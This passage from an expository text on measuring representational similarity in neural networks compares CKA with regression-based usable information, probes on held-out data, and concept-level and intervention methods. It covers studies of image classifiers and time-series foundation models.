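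Unlike CKA, usable information depends on which variable is predicted from the other. Predicting the concept from a layer tests whether the concept is decodable, while predicting the layer from the concept tests how much of the layer's variance the concept accounts for. Lampinen and colleagues also used the second approach to measure the strength of a feature. To compare two representations, Almudévar and Ortega keep only the lower of the two $R^2$ values. For a concept, keeping both is more informative, as the constructed examples show.

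| Representation | CKA | $R^2$, concept from layer | $R^2$, layer from concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, plus one unrelated signal at scale 0.3 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Concept, plus a hundred faint unrelated directions | 0.995 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Concept, plus one unrelated signal at scale 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One unit that correlates with the concept at 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The two representations with a CKA of 0.71 have different faults. One contains the whole concept and something else, and the other contains a noisy version of the concept and nothing else decodable. In the second row, CKA is nearly perfect although the concept accounts for only half the variance. The two regressions cost little more to compute than CKA, and they show in each row how much of the concept is missing and how much else is present. They give the same values for the second and third rows, however,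 and only CKA shows whether the unrelated variance is spread thinly or lies along one strong direction. (For a one-column concept, the last column is also the square of the cosine behind the Procrustes distance, which explains why that measure is better at detecting faint extra directions.)

Almudévar and Ortega also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. In the fully connected networks, they computed how well a rotation and one overall change of scale could turn one layer into the other. CKA followed this closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.937 across pairs. In their terms, CKA approximates what a predictor could recover if it could rotate a representation and rescale it uniformly, but not stretch some directions more than others.

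Their other finding gives more reason to trust a high score. They connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map, a method called stitching. As the similarity between the layers approached 1, the stitched network almost always kept at least 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity did equally well, so high similarity was almost always sufficient for keeping that accuracy, but not necessary.

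This seems to conflict with the failure on the frontal eye field recordings. A likely explanation is that an image classifier puts the classes it has to predict in strong directions of its layers, whereas the attended feature in the recordings was in weaker ones. Their theorem also requires each layer to reconstruct the other perfectly, and a CKA of 0.995 falls short of that. The result should therefore be reassuring about exchanging layers between two supervised vision models, but it is less useful for testing whether a network encodes a concept it never had to output. Almudévar and Ortega did not test Transformers or language models.

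### When training has raised the score

A high CKA score is weaker evidence that a concept is encoded if the score was part of the training loss. If a layer in a network trained without a CKA loss scored 0.99 against the hour, that would be surprising, and the layer would have to be closely related to the time to explain it. But if the loss rewards a score near 1, we should expect one from any network in which training worked, whatever else the component contains.

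The CKA loss is likely to leave some unrelated information in a unit, because the gradient that removes it weakens as the unrelated signal shrinks. At scale 0.3, this gradient is about 13 times weaker than at scale 1. It is weakest when the signal is too small to detect from the CKA score. If the signal helps the network predict electricity use, even a small gradient from the forecasting loss can keep it there.

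In an extreme case, Cloos and colleagues' synthetic data reached scores near 1 without any network or task. Davari and colleagues had earlier trained networks whose layer-to-layer scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree, with little effect on the networks' accuracy.

A high score on inputs from a later year would still show that the network learned an arrangement that generalises. To learn what information the component contains, researchers need a measure that training did not optimise. They could use the two regressions or the Procrustes distance, but the Procrustes distance is similar enough to CKA that a probe for specific unwanted information would be a better test.

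### Probes on held-out inputs

A probe gives the most direct evidence that a concept is decodable, if researchers test it on inputs it was not trained on. With time series, choosing those inputs at random is not enough. Two windows of electricity readings that start an hour apart contain nearly the same data, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole weeks or months avoids most of this overlap.

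A good result on new inputs still needs to be compared with baselines. In the experiment with an easy and a hard feature, a linear probe on the last hidden layer recovered the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy before the network was trained, because the feature was one of the inputs and random layers preserve much of their input. Running the same probe on the raw inputs and on an untrained network shows how much of the accuracy training can explain, and shuffling the labels shows how much is due to chance.

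*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* uses probes to find concepts in Chronos and MOMENT, two networks pretrained on large collections of time series. The probes are tested on synthetic series with seven known patterns, including a steady trend, a sudden change of level, a sudden change in variability, and a sum of sine waves. A linear probe on each layer learns to predict the pattern's parameters, such as the slope of the trend, from four fifths of the series, and the rest are kept for testing.

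The probes recovered most patterns well by the second layer. Changes in variability became clearer in deeper layers, and the frequencies of sine waves were among the hardest to recover. The study uses CKA to compare layers with one another, not with these patterns. This is sensible because a high CKA between layers 5 and 6 shows that they arrange the series similarly, but not whether the slope can be recovered from either layer, which the probes test.

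The study also suggests that a high similarity score can miss interference between patterns. For most pairs of patterns, adding the activations for each pattern alone gave a vector with a cosine similarity close to 1 to the activations for a series with both. But probes trained on single patterns did worse on the combined series, so the network may not simply represent each pattern separately and add them.

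A large average can make a cosine misleading in this way. If two activation vectors share a component of length 10 and differ only in perpendicular parts of length 1, their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. A probe depends on those small differences. CKA's centering removes the shared component, but small differences can still contribute little to the score, as with the weak directions above.

Probes also have weaknesses. Schnoor and colleagues studied concept activation vectors, the directions that Concept Distillation also uses. To find a direction for "stripes", a researcher needs images with stripes and images without them. They show that the fairly arbitrary choice of images without stripes can strongly affect the vector.

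They also attacked TCAV, a popular score that measures how often moving along the vector would raise the network's output for a class. By manipulating the vector for a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could raise or lower the sensitivity values used to compute the score for chosen classes. This is a worst case, but even an honest researcher could get a different answer by choosing different images without stripes. Repeating the probe with several sets of these images shows how much the result depends on the choice.

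### Comparing concept by concept

Another way to avoid the averaging in CKA is to break a comparison into concepts. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, do this for two image networks:

1. Cut images of one class into patches and record both networks' activations.
2. Split each network's activation matrix into ten concepts, so that $A \approx UW$. Each column of $U$ gives the strength of one concept in every patch, and each row of $W$ gives the pattern of activations for that concept.
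3. Train a sparse linear regression to predict the concept strengths of the first network from the activations of the second.
4. Correlate the predicted and real strengths on the patches, which gives one score per concept, and repeat in the other direction.

They tested the method on two networks trained to recognise birds. In the first network's training data, a small pink square appeared on 70% of the images of one species, the common eider, so it could help identify that species. In the second network's data, the square appeared on half the images of every species, so it gave no information about which species was shown. Both networks classified about 34% of the test images correctly.

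One of the first network's concepts responded to the pink square, and the second network's similarity to it was about 0. Two other concepts had high similarity. A single score for the whole layer would have combined these results, so a reader could not have told whether the networks differed slightly on every concept or completely on one.

On ordinary images, the method found that a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision Transformer could not reproduce. The Transformer's predictions responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. This interpretation is based on looking at the patches, and the concepts depend on the algorithm that extracted them. Kondapaneni and colleagues also note that ten concepts reproduce some networks' activations better than others', which may affect the scores.

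In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) treat each concept as a dense cluster of activations, which can be curved, rather than assuming it is a straight direction. They compress a layer's activations to at most 50 dimensions, find the clusters, and score how strongly each activation belongs to each one. Two networks are similar if the same pairs of inputs belong together in both, and researchers can examine the difference for each pair of concepts.

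The analysis covered four vision Transformers with the same design but different training. The representations of networks trained with more supervision, such as class labels, had less semantic structure. A comparison based on linear directions might have missed clusters that curve through the representation space.

The result depends on many choices, including how the compression balances nearby against distant points, the minimum cluster size, and which inputs the algorithm discards as noise. Vielhaben and colleagues chose these settings to get dense, well-separated clusters, which is reasonable but could favour concepts of that kind. The differences for individual pairs of concepts also add up to an upper limit on the total difference, rather than to the total itself.

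Both methods look for unnamed concepts and leave people to interpret them. If researchers already have named concepts, a simpler table can serve much of the same purpose. For the forecasting model, the table would show how well, on held-out weeks, each of the three components predicts the hour, the AR model's output and recent consumption. If the hour component predicted consumption much better than the hour itself does, it would contain information beyond the hour.

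### Interventions

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. The timestamp experiment in the previous section did this for one component. Kondapaneni and colleagues test single concepts similarly. They replace the strength of one concept with the values predicted from the other network, rebuild the activations from $U$ and $W$, and run the rest of the first network on them.

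When a concept contributed a lot to the network's decisions, poorer predictions of it changed the output more. Replacing concepts that contributed little did not change the output, even if the other network represented them badly. A low similarity score can therefore reflect a difference that does not matter for the task.

Interventions can also mislead. Replacing one part of a layer and keeping the rest can create a combination of activations that no real input would produce, and the output may change for that reason alone. If the hour component also contains a second signal, copying the whole component tests both signals together, unless researchers change the activations only along the direction that encodes the hour.

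A lack of effect is just as hard to interpret. Suppose two units both equal 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the next layer outputs the sign of their average. Setting either unit to zero halves the average but leaves its sign unchanged, so testing the units one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither. Setting both to zero would remove the concept from the output.
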